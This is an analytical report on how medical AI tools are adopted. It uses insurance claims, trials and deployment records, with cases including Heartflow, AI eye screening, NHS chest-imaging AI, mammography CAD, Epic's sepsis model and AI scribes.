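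A survey can count the hospitals that use AI without measuring how much they use it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals surveyed in 2023 used AI or predictive models. A hospital with one model for predicting missed appointments counts the same in that figure as a hospital that runs AI on every scan.

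Site counts are even weaker evidence of use. Heartflow, which sells software that analyses heart scans, had more than 1,465 American accounts at the end of 2025, but according to its annual report, a facility is counted once it is able to send scans. The report also gives the number of analyses customers ordered, which is good evidence of use because Heartflow charges for each one.

The ranking assumes the tool has a billing code. For a chest X-ray program without one, insurance claims are useless and deployment records are the best source.

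### What American claims show

American providers bill insurers with codes that the American Medical Association creates. A new technology usually starts with a temporary code, which lets researchers track its use but does not guarantee payment, according to *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*. The association reviews temporary codes after five years and can replace them with permanent ones. By late 2024, only two machine-learning tools had permanent codes, according to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*. One was an eye-screening tool and the other was Heartflow's coronary analysis.

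The same two services ranked highest in the first large study of insurance claims for AI. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023, mostly from commercial insurers, and found 16 AI procedures with their own billing codes.

| Procedure | Example product | Code started | Claims by June 2023 |
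|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | Heartflow | 2018 | 67,306 |
| Diabetic eye disease | LumineticsCore | January 2021 | 15,097 |
| Plaque in the coronary arteries | Cleerly | January 2021 | 4,459 |
| Liver MRI | LiverMultiScan | January 2021 | 2,428 |
| Twelve others combined | | 2022 or 2023 | 2,220 |

Coronary analysis and eye screening accounted for 90% of the claims, while six of the 16 procedures had four claims or fewer. The age of the codes explains much of this difference. All four procedures with more than 1,000 claims had codes by January 2021, and the other twelve codes started later. Some were only a few months old, so it is too early to conclude that only a quarter of coded AI tools ever catch on. Age doesn't explain all of the difference, since eye screening had six times as many claims as liver MRI even though their codes started on the same date.

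The study also leaves out most radiology AI, which hospitals usually bill under codes that cover ordinary scans too. Wu and colleagues excluded those shared codes because nobody could tell which claims involved AI. Stroke-alert software is missing because it was paid for differently. For one product, Medicare paid a supplement of up to $1,040 on the hospital's bill for a stroke, according to *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*. So hospitals may be using a tool even if it is missing from Wu's table.

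Claim counts also overstate the number of patients. Until 2024, four temporary codes covered different parts of the coronary analysis, so one patient could generate several claims. Zink, Boone and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare*, counted 28,343 claims for 15,873 patients, or about 1.8 per patient. If the ratio was similar among commercial insurers, Wu's 67,306 coronary claims represent about 38,000 people.

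### Medicare and newer claims data

Use has grown quickly since Wu's study, from a very low base. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the law and consulting firm Manatt, covers traditional Medicare and its private plans. Across both, the number of people who received a service with an AI billing code rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023.

One trial may account for over a third of the 2023 total. Almost 40,000 people had an AI analysis of their electrocardiogram under a code that began in January 2023, and Manatt links the surge to a trial at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Without those patients the total would be around 65,000, still 25 times the 2018 figure. Extrapolating from the full total would count the trial's patients as routine demand, although a trial can end. In 2023 Minnesota had nearly 13,000 recipients per million beneficiaries, compared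 with 136 in Vermont.

Morton, in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, reports on a study by Liao and colleagues, which found that traditional Medicare paid for 39,535 of the 83,392 AI services radiologists billed from 2018 to 2023 (47%). For 2023 alone, it paid for 17,014 of 53,586 (32%). Subtracting 2023 from the total gives a rate of about 76% for 2018 to 2022.

The data don't show why Medicare denied the claims. Regional contractors have different coverage rules, and some denials may have been for billing errors. A denied claim still suggests that a radiologist used the software, so use and the share of claims paid moved in different directions in 2023. Coronary analysis made up 91% of the paid services, leaving fewer than 3,700 over six years for everything else.

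Use of AI with a billing code was still very rare among working-age adults in 2023. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that annual use rose from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. Over the whole period, 8,272 of 16 million eligible patients, or about one in 1,900, received at least one service. Three-quarters of the services were coronary analyses.

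The most recent figures come from Serif Health, a company that sells data on medical prices. In its claims sample, the number of patients who received an AI service rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025, according to *AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Pajerowski, 2026). The number of providers billing for these services rose more slowly, from 827 to a peak of 1,161. The average rose from about eight patients per provider each month to about 15, so existing users probably account for much of the growth.

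A contracted rate is very weak evidence of use. Over 200,000 provider organisations had agreed rates with insurers for at least one of these services, but only about 1,000 billed for them. Pajerowski takes the agreed rates as a sign that the means of payment are already in place, which may be too generous because insurers' price files can list rates for services that a provider has never offered.

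Readers can check some billing codes in Medicare's public files, which now extend to 2024. According to *Public Reporting Completeness of Medicare Remote Monitoring Services*, these files leave out commercial insurers, Medicare's private plans and claims billed by institutions such as hospitals. Without the institutional claims, the files would miss much of Heartflow's business.

### Turning claims into a rate of use

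A count of claims needs a denominator. In Zink's data, 323 hospitals billed traditional Medicare for Heartflow's analysis in 2022, up from 66 in 2018, but the median hospital submitted only 30 claims over the five years, and the busiest fifth submitted two-thirds of the total. These hospitals were larger and more profitable than others with the right kind of scanner.

Among patients who had a diagnostic CT scan of their coronary arteries, 2.2% also had the Heartflow analysis. The company estimates that about a third of scanned patients have the degree of narrowing the analysis is intended for. If that is right, roughly one suitable patient in 15 received it.

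By 2025, Heartflow reported 195,000 American patients, which it put at 19% of all such scans. If a third of all patients scanned were suitable for the analysis, more than half of the suitable patients were getting it. This estimate covers different patients from the earlier one and depends on the company's own view of its market, but the increase is too large to be explained by the method alone.

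### Heartflow and autonomous eye screening

Both market leaders had a solid accuracy trial before clearance. Heartflow's software uses a CT scan to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow, which doctors usually measure by threading a wire into the artery. In the NXT trial of 254 patients, the software's estimate matched the wire measurement in 86% of vessels, compared with 65% for a doctor's reading of the scan alone.

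LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, photographs the back of the eye and decides without a doctor whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The system detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly gave a negative result for 91% of the others.

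| | Heartflow coronary analysis | LumineticsCore |
|---|---|---|
| FDA decision | De Novo, November 2014 | De Novo, April 2018 |
| First billing code | 2018 (temporary) | January 2021 (permanent) |
| Medicare payment per use | $1,450.50 in 2018; $1,017 in 2025 | About $45 |
| Median private rate found by Wu and colleagues | $910 | $128 |
| Claims found by Wu and colleagues | 67,306 | 15,097 |

Wu and colleagues date Heartflow's first approval to 2019, which would put payment before clearance. The company's annual report gives the 2014 date.

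The later trials measured more than accuracy. PRECISE, which Heartflow sponsored, assigned 2,103 people with suspected heart disease either to a CT scan, with the software where needed, or to the usual tests. The CT group had 69% fewer invasive angiograms that led to no treatment. This is level 4 evidence on the six-level efficacy scale, because it concerns what doctors did. The trial changed the test as well as adding the software, so it can't show how much the software contributed. FORECAST, a British trial of 1,400 patients, also found fewer invasive angiograms with the Heartflow pathway, but no cost saving, which was its main outcome.

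The newer FUSION trial may better isolate the software's effect. Heartflow's *Late Breaking Data from Independent Government-Funded Trial at ESC* (2026) reports that adding the analysis cut unnecessary invasive procedures by nearly half. The strongest evidence about patients' health is still for the CT scan itself. In SCOT-HEART, a trial of 4,146 patients in Scotland that did not use Heartflow's software, adding a scan to standard care reduced deaths and heart attacks by 41% over five years.

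Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) ran ACCESS, a randomised trial of AI eye screening in 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. The trial measured whether patients were screened, and was too small and short to show whether the AI test helped preserve their sight.

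Heartflow had over four times as many claims as AI eye screening in Wu's data, even though guidelines recommend regular eye exams for tens of millions of Americans with diabetes, far more people than have coronary CT scans. At the median private rates, Heartflow's claims would have been worth about $61 million and the eye-screening claims about $2 million.

### Did trials or payment drive the growth?

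Insurance claims alone can't show whether a cleared tool is used, because they don't capture use from before the tool had a billing code. Heartflow had been selling its analysis since 2015, according to Radiology Business' *Imaging artificial intelligence vendor files for $100M IPO*, but claims show none of its use before 2018. Some of the apparent rise in use after payment began therefore only reflects the start of the records.

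Medicare began paying hospitals $1,450.50 per analysis in January 2018, as Heartflow (2017) announced. For 2020 the rate was $950.50, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases Final 2020 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule and Hospital Outpatient Rules* (2019). Annual claims in Zink's data still rose from 1,083 in 2018 to 12,363 in 2022, when Medicare also began paying doctors' offices. Adequate payment seems to have mattered more than the exact rate.

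Heartflow's own count of paid analyses, which covers the next stage, was about 89,000 in 2023, 135,000 in 2024 and 198,000 in 2025. The count grew 51% in 2024, possibly because the results of PRECISE came out in 2023 and a permanent code replaced the four temporary ones in January 2024. Hospital payment also rose by about 7%, according to AuntMinnie's *New CPT code issued for FFR-CT*.

The quarterly figures are slight evidence that the code increased use. Analyses rose by 16% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, compared with 7% a year later, although Heartflow says first quarters tend to be weak. But doctors were also taking in the trial's results in early 2024, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the code.

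Another payment change had a less visible effect. Cardiovascular Business' *Heartflow, a leader in AI-powered imaging evaluations, files for IPO* reports that Medicare more than doubled what it pays hospitals for the underlying CT scan. The increase took effect in 2025, but Heartflow's volume grew by 47% that year, slightly less than the year before. Fast-growing companies normally slow down as they get bigger, so the higher payment may have prevented a larger slowdown.

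Heartflow's second product is a clearer case, because its revenue is visible both before and after insurers began to cover it widely. The FDA cleared Plaque Analysis, which measures fatty deposits in the arteries, in October 2022. In 2025, the older coronary analysis still brought in 98% of Heartflow's $176 million in revenue, which leaves at most about $3.5 million for Plaque Analysis.

Several large commercial insurers began covering Plaque Analysis in October 2025, and a permanent code followed in January 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 the product earned $11.8 million, more than three times the maximum for all of 2025. According to *What Heartflow (HTFL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Wallace, 2026), the company expected about 1,300 accounts to be using it by the end of the year, up from close to 500 at the start.

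Insurance payment explains the jump in 2026 better than new evidence does, because the main studies of the plaque product were already available by 2024. Payment had its effect partly by changing Heartflow's behaviour. The company had deliberately limited its marketing until coverage improved, so its sales staff began promoting the product at roughly the same time as insurers began paying for it.

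Heartflow credits a study called DECODE with supporting Medicare's coverage decision. Three cardiologists wrote treatment plans for 100 patients, then changed 66% of the plans after seeing the plaque results, but no patient's treatment changed as a result. After Heartflow had won its main coverage, better evidence came from a registry in which patients managed with Plaque Analysis had 34% fewer major cardiovascular events within a year than matched patients who had only the scan. Matching can't remove every difference between the two groups.

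For Heartflow, trials helped to persuade payers, but payment better explains when use took off. The eye-screening test shows the limits of payment as an explanation. It has had a permanent code since 2021, and Pajerowski found it to be arguably the most widely contracted AI service in the country. But 100 tests at Medicare's rate bring a clinic only about $4,500, which has to cover the camera, software and staff time. One hundred coronary analyses bring a hospital about $100,000 before it pays Heartflow. A forecaster should ask how much money a provider has left after buying the tool, as well as whether a code exists.

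Payment can also come before any good evidence of benefit, as it did with computer-aided mammography. Heavy use of a tool doesn't guarantee that its maker stays solvent. Heartflow lost $117 million in 2025, eleven years after its first clearance, and had accumulated losses of $1.1 billion. It held $253 million in cash and investments at the end of September 2026 and expected to generate cash by mid-2028.

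Heartflow's count of analyses rose by 89.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but it includes a patient twice if they get both products from one scan. The company's forecast for the older product alone implied growth of about 37% in the final quarter, which is probably closer to the growth in patients.

### Chest imaging in England

England has a deployment record for tools that had funding from the start. In June 2023 the government announced a £21 million fund to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans into NHS hospitals and speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer and other conditions. The products already had the regulatory marks they needed for sale.

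In September 2023, NICE called for more research before the NHS adopted AI software for suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays requested by family doctors. Hospitals already using the software could continue only as part of an evaluation. NICE had found no good studies comparing radiologists with and without the software in these patients, so it was still unclear whether the software helped.

The programme went ahead anyway, in 66 hospital trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals) grouped into 12 imaging networks. NICE's advice therefore did not predict what the NHS would buy. Ministers wanted shorter waits for a cancer diagnosis and had set aside money for AI. The fund was also broader than the advice, which covered X-rays in one group of patients.

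Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), a team led by University College London, interviewed staff and suppliers for *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. The networks were due to finish contracting by the end of 2023 but took four to ten months longer, so no trust could have gone live through the programme before about spring 2024. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts (65%) were using the tools in clinical practice.

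The causes lay mostly in buying and installing the software rather than in its accuracy. Busy clinicians had to find time to choose a product, and the suppliers' bids contained so much technical detail that staff struggled to assess them. Hospitals then had to connect the software to old IT systems that differed from site to site. Some senior clinicians worried about who would be accountable if the AI made a mistake. Trusts did better when they had a dedicated project manager and could share expertise across their network.

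Even with central funding and national support, about a third of the hospitals had not started using the software 18 months after the contracts were due, which is a useful base rate for forecasts. A vendor's announcement that it has "won" 20 hospitals is therefore not enough reason to forecast 20 live sites within a year. Hospitals that have to find their own money and staff will probably be slower, although some may be keener because they chose the project themselves.

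The count also does not cover how many X-rays the software read at each trust, or whether radiologists acted on the results. Patients' waiting times would be the next thing to check. A shorter wait for a scan report would be a change in process, but it would not show whether doctors found more cancers early enough to treat them.

### Validated models that nobody adopted

Most clinical prediction models never reach procurement. Researchers often publish a model, such as a formula that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack, and do no further work on it. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent and reveals worse prognostic discrimination* (Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues, 2015) followed up 127 newly published models and found that only 32 (25%) had been externally validated, meaning tested on patients from places or periods that the developers had not used.

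*Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk in the general population* (Damen, Hooft and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar pattern among 363 models. Researchers had externally validated 36% of them, but independent teams had validated only 19%.

Routine use is rarer still, though harder to count. *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 494 studies of AI in intensive care. Of these, 476 only analysed past data and ten tested a model in clinical care. None reported patient outcomes from a model in routine use. A hospital may use a model without publishing anything, so this doesn't prove that no intensive care unit had adopted one by 2021. But it does show that a published model with good accuracy is usually still far from routine use.

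These percentages don't apply to cleared products, because a firm that has paid for an FDA submission plans to find customers, while many academic models have no company planning to sell them. External validation can also result from popularity. For example, researchers have tested the Framingham heart-risk scores many times because doctors already use them.

Some cleared tools with good trials have also gone unused, at least as far as claims show. The d-Nav system adjusts insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Bergenstal, Johnson and colleagues (2019) tested it in a randomised trial of 181 patients, published in *The Lancet*. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by 1.0 percentage point with the system plus professional support and by 0.3 points with support alone, a larger difference than AspyreRx achieved. Wu and colleagues found a single claim for automated insulin dosing.

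The d-Nav code was only five months old when the claims data ended, and the maker may have had contracts that generated no claims, so the single claim doesn't mean that doctors rejected the system. Still, a successful trial four years earlier had not led to visible use by the time the code existed. Anyone forecasting use from the trial would also have needed to ask how patients would get the product.

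### Cleared AI makers that were sold

Zebra Medical Vision, an Israeli company, had several FDA clearances for software that checks ordinary scans for disease. One product finds spinal fractures on CT scans taken for other reasons. The imaging company Nanox agreed to buy Zebra in August 2021 and completed the purchase that November. The price was $100 million in Nanox shares, with up to $100 million more if Zebra met certain targets.

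Zebra had raised roughly $57 million, so its investors didn't obviously lose money on the day of the sale. But they received Nanox shares, which lost more than half their value by the end of 2022. A billing code for the spine analysis started in January 2022, just after the sale, and Wu and colleagues found one claim under it in its first 17 months. The code was new and temporary, and a hospital had little reason to bill under it if insurers wouldn't pay.

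Paige, a New York company, had a stronger regulatory record. In September 2021 the FDA granted its De Novo request for software that helps pathologists find prostate cancer on biopsy slides, the first AI product of its kind. In the supporting study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides with and without the software, which improved their detection of cancer by about 7 percentage points on average. Laboratories could use it only if they had already digitized their slides, and many had not.

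Tempus, which sells genetic tests and medical data, bought Paige in August 2025 for $81.25 million, mostly in shares, and took over Paige's remaining commitment to buy cloud computing from Microsoft. The price was less than half of the more than $200 million Paige had raised from investors. Tempus emphasised Paige's collection of almost seven million digitised slides and the team that built its models, which suggests that the cleared product was not the main reason for the purchase.

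## Tools that spread before the evidence arrived

The d-Nav insulin system had a successful trial but, as far as insurance claims show, almost no users. Other tools became routine before anyone knew whether they helped. A forecaster has to study both kinds. Otherwise, a predictor can look good only because nobody checked the tools it would have rejected.

The cases below were chosen because the tools spread, so they can't show whether tools with good trials survived more often than tools without them. That comparison requires survival rates for both groups. If 40 of 50 tools with good trials were still in use after five years, and so were 160 of 200 tools without them, the survival rate would be 80% in both groups. The likelihood ratio would be 1, meaning that good trials did not predict survival. The cases do show where a forecaster who expected weak evidence to stop a tool would have been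 wrong, and what drove adoption in the absence of strong evidence.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist can check them after a first reading. R2 Technology applied for premarket approval, the most demanding American route to market, for its ImageChecker CAD system in December 1997 and received it on 26 June 1998, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record.

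Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that radiologists using the device found almost 88 of every 100 cancers, up from about 80. But *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) later pointed out that the early studies were laboratory tests on selected mammograms. Such tests provide level 2 evidence on the six-level efficacy scale.

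Congress required Medicare to cover computer-aided detection (CAD), and Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and by 2008 they used it for 74% of those in the Medicare population. Clinics were also replacing film with digital images in those years, which made CAD easier to add. According to Radiology Business, 91% of facilities with digital mammography had CAD in 2008 and 92% had it in 2016.

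The first large study of CAD in everyday practice appeared in 2007, nine years after approval. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. A follow-up in 2011, summarised by NEJM Clinician, covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres. Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers the radiologist flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy women given the all-clear.

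| Study | Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Before and after CAD at seven facilities | 80.4% before, 84.0% after (not significant) | 90.2% before, 87.2% after | 4.15 before, 4.20 after |
| 2011 | Before and after CAD at 25 centres | No change | 91.9% before, 91.4% after | Not given in the summary |
| 2015 | Without and with CAD | 87.3% without, 85.3% with (not significant) | 91.4% without, 91.6% with | 4.1 in both groups |

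The 2007 study also found that biopsies rose by about 20% after facilities introduced CAD. It included only 156 mammograms read with CAD from women with cancer, so it could have missed a real gain in sensitivity. The 2015 study included 2,520 such mammograms and found no gain either. It found no increase in false alarms, so the harm seen in 2007 may have faded as software improved and radiologists learned to ignore incorrect marks.

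More worryingly, among the 107 radiologists in the 2015 study who sometimes used CAD and sometimes didn't, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. They may have paid less attention to areas the software left unmarked. Lehman and colleagues advised caution because this was a subgroup and the radiologists may have used CAD for harder cases.

They also calculated that, at best, CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, and that the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. This helps explain why the laboratory gain disappeared, since testing on a set of images rich in cancers makes the job look much easier than it is.

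CAD did better as a replacement for a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reported a randomized British trial of 31,057 women. One reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers found 87.7%, although the single reader recalled slightly more women for further tests. American clinics generally used only one reader, so they had no second reader for CAD to replace.

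The negative studies had little effect on use. Keen and colleagues, who collected the facility figures, suggested that radiologists found CAD useful for spotting tiny calcium deposits, and that some didn't know of the negative evidence or didn't accept it. They also suggested, according to MedImaging, that a court might regard CAD as part of the standard of care. A radiologist who switched it off and then missed a cancer could face a lawsuit that was hard to defend.

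Lehman and colleagues estimated that computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography cost over $400 million a year. Joshua Fenton, a family physician who had studied CAD for years, called for Medicare to stop paying for it (Medical Xpress, *Researcher advocates ending Medicare coverage of controversial mammography tool*, 2015). Medicare stopped in 2018 (UCLA Health, *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution*), 20 years after CAD was approved and 11 years after the first large negative study.

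Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography was listed, paid for and used for two decades without being shown to benefit American patients. Forecasters shouldn't count this against newer mammography AI, which found more cancers in a large Swedish randomised trial.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the record software used by 56% of American hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2018 Epic released a model, since adopted by hundreds of hospitals, that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

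Epic's model came bundled with software those hospitals already had. It used data that staff were entering anyway, and its alerts appeared in the same system. Hospitals could skip the tendering and the IT connections that delayed England's chest-imaging programme. Epic also offered incentives of up to $1 million to health systems that adopted its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic still runs the grant programme, and one Louisiana health system received $755,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*. The criteria now cover many features besides AI.

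While the model was spreading, the evidence for it came from Epic itself, which reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. AUROC, a common score for such models, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. NHLBI, the American government's heart and lung research institute, reports that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Those figures imply that about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Some journalists misread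 the AUROC as meaning that the model was "correct 63% of the time".

Part of the gap came from definitions. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, and one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong given that definition, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. But the researchers thought billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to doctors. In reply, Epic cited falls in sepsis deaths of 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale. These falls are encouraging but hard to attribute to the tool, since hospitals that install a sepsis alert often also retrain staff and revise their treatment rules.

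Later studies supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patient records and found an AUROC of 0.65. The confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, is entirely below the range Epic reported.

A 2024 study of 77,000 adults suggested a reason. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, according to HealthITAnalytics. That fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model was probably picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered, and alerts based on those signs come too late to help them.

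Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, before the Michigan paper came out, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new version uses the international definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

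| | Original version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version is clearly better, and its accuracy held up when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. It still produces many false alarms, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. The study wasn't designed to test whether the alerts save lives.

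Hospitals again adopted the model long before independent researchers tested it at several health systems. By August 2025, six months before their study appeared, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan paper. These figures come from Epic and count installations. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that some hospitals turned the original alerts off and that doctors elsewhere learned to ignore them.

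Rival sepsis models haven't displaced Epic's, despite generally higher reported accuracy. Wong and colleagues name three such rivals, none of which comes with the record software that most hospitals use.

### AI scribes

Scribes spread even faster. By the middle of 2025, about 63% of the American hospitals that use Epic's records had adopted one.

Most AI scribes do not need FDA clearance. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software for administration and for keeping patient records. A program that drafts a note for the doctor to correct and sign can fit within those exemptions. A scribe that also suggested a diagnosis would have to meet the separate conditions for decision-support software to be exempt.

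The early evidence came mostly from small studies without a comparison group. A larger one, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), surveyed clinicians at several health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Volunteers keen to try a new tool may well feel better after a month for reasons that won't last, so the true effect is probably smaller.

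Two randomised trials published in 2025 give a better estimate. Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the comparison group. With DAX Copilot the reduction was 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Both scribes lowered the doctors' own ratings of their workload, by 40 points for DAX Copilot and 32 for Nabla on a 400-point scale. The effect on a typical note was small partly because the doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits.

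Afshar and colleagues gave 66 clinicians in Wisconsin access to a third scribe, Abridge, at randomly chosen times. Exhaustion and disengagement from work fell, but professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, did not rise significantly. Doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so expectations may account for part of the improvement in how they felt. Time logs, which don't have that problem, showed less improvement.

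An August 2026 review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled these trials with other research and found that scribes reduced documentation time slightly on average, but the confidence interval ran from a large saving to a moderate increase. The results for burnout also varied too much to predict the effect at a new hospital.

In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026), a scribe cut the time spent on notes by 69% during simulated consultations. As a forecast for a real clinic, that figure would have overestimated the saving in the Lukac trial at least sevenfold.

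A fuller note can justify a higher charge, which would give hospitals a reason to keep paying for a scribe that saved little time. Neither trial had billing as its main outcome, but in an observational study at the University of California, San Francisco, Holmgren and colleagues found that doctors billed for slightly more work after adopting a scribe. If that holds elsewhere, hospitals will gain at insurers' expense, and insurers may respond by paying less for such visits. None of this research shows whether patients are healthier.

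### Chatbots and reference tools

Patients can use general chatbots without any decision by a hospital or insurer. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT questions about health and wellness. Patients had started using ChatGPT for other reasons, and asking it a health question cost them nothing extra.

OpenEvidence answers clinical questions with references to published research. It is free to American clinicians and funded by advertising. The company counted about 18 million questions from clinicians in December 2025. Manatt found that about 105,000 people on Medicare received a service with an AI billing code in all of 2023. One figure counts questions and the other counts patients, and nobody outside the company has checked its count, but the gap is too large for either problem to explain.

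When these products spread, the evidence for them was mainly scores on medical exam questions. Trials of chatbots with real patients came later and gave less impressive results.

FDA policy helps explain why reference tools could spread without clearance. The Cures Act exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the agency reinterpreted in January 2026 in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

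- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals from a device.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical references.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace it.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and needn't rely mainly on the software.

The new guidance loosens the third condition in practice. The FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The 2022 version expected such software to offer more than one option. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the FDA issued the change without asking for public comment and calls this unusual for a revision of this size.

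The fourth condition may be weaker than it sounds, because a doctor with two minutes between patients is unlikely to read the references a tool lists. The guidance also defines which software is regulated, not what evidence it needs, so exempt software needs no proof that its advice helps anyone.

By contrast, software that advises patients directly generally still counts as a device, according to the CITI Program. General chatbots avoid this mainly because a product's legal status depends on what its maker intends it for. Their makers state that they are not for diagnosis or treatment, although many people use them for those purposes.

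The lack of clearance is therefore weak evidence about any of these products. It should count against a tool only when the rules require that tool to have clearance.

### Digital diabetes programmes

Employers and health plans had paid for digital diabetes programmes for years before PHTI assessed them in March 2024. The programmes typically combine a connected glucose meter with an app and coaching. PHTI looked at products from eight companies: DarioHealth, Glooko, Omada, Perry Health, Teladoc, Verily, Vida and Virta.

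The Peterson Health Technology Institute's 2024 evaluation of digital diabetes programmes concluded that most of them lowered HbA1c only slightly more than usual care did. The improvement was too small to prevent much spending on complications, so the programmes raised total costs. Virta was a partial exception because its very low-carbohydrate diet seemed to help some patients reduce their medication, though few people can keep to such a diet.

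Several companies objected that PHTI had relied on old studies or left out favourable ones. The complaint has some merit for software that changes every year. But a company whose newer version works better can run a new trial, and employers had been paying for the software without one.

The market survived the assessment. Omada went public 15 months later, in June 2025, and raised about $150 million. By then it was also selling support for people on the new weight-loss drugs, so investors were buying a somewhat different business from the one PHTI had assessed. Teladoc and DarioHealth kept selling their programmes and continued to lose money. Teladoc's biggest loss came before the assessment, in 2022, when it wrote off $13.4 billion, mostly from its $18.5 billion purchase of the diabetes company Livongo in 2020. The other five companies were private and published few figures.

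So a negative review did not predict whether a company would stay solvent in the first year or two. Contracts with employers often run for several years, so any effect on payment may not have appeared yet.

### Should low-risk tools spread first?

Some tools may reasonably spread before anyone has tested them thoroughly. If a scribe makes a mistake, the doctor can correct it before signing the note. A trial can take two years, and by then the maker has replaced the version under test. Waiting also leaves doctors writing notes in the evening while researchers collect data. NICE accepts part of this argument, and its framework requires no proof of effectiveness for software that only saves staff time. In the United States, the FDA's commissioner presented the 2026 guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

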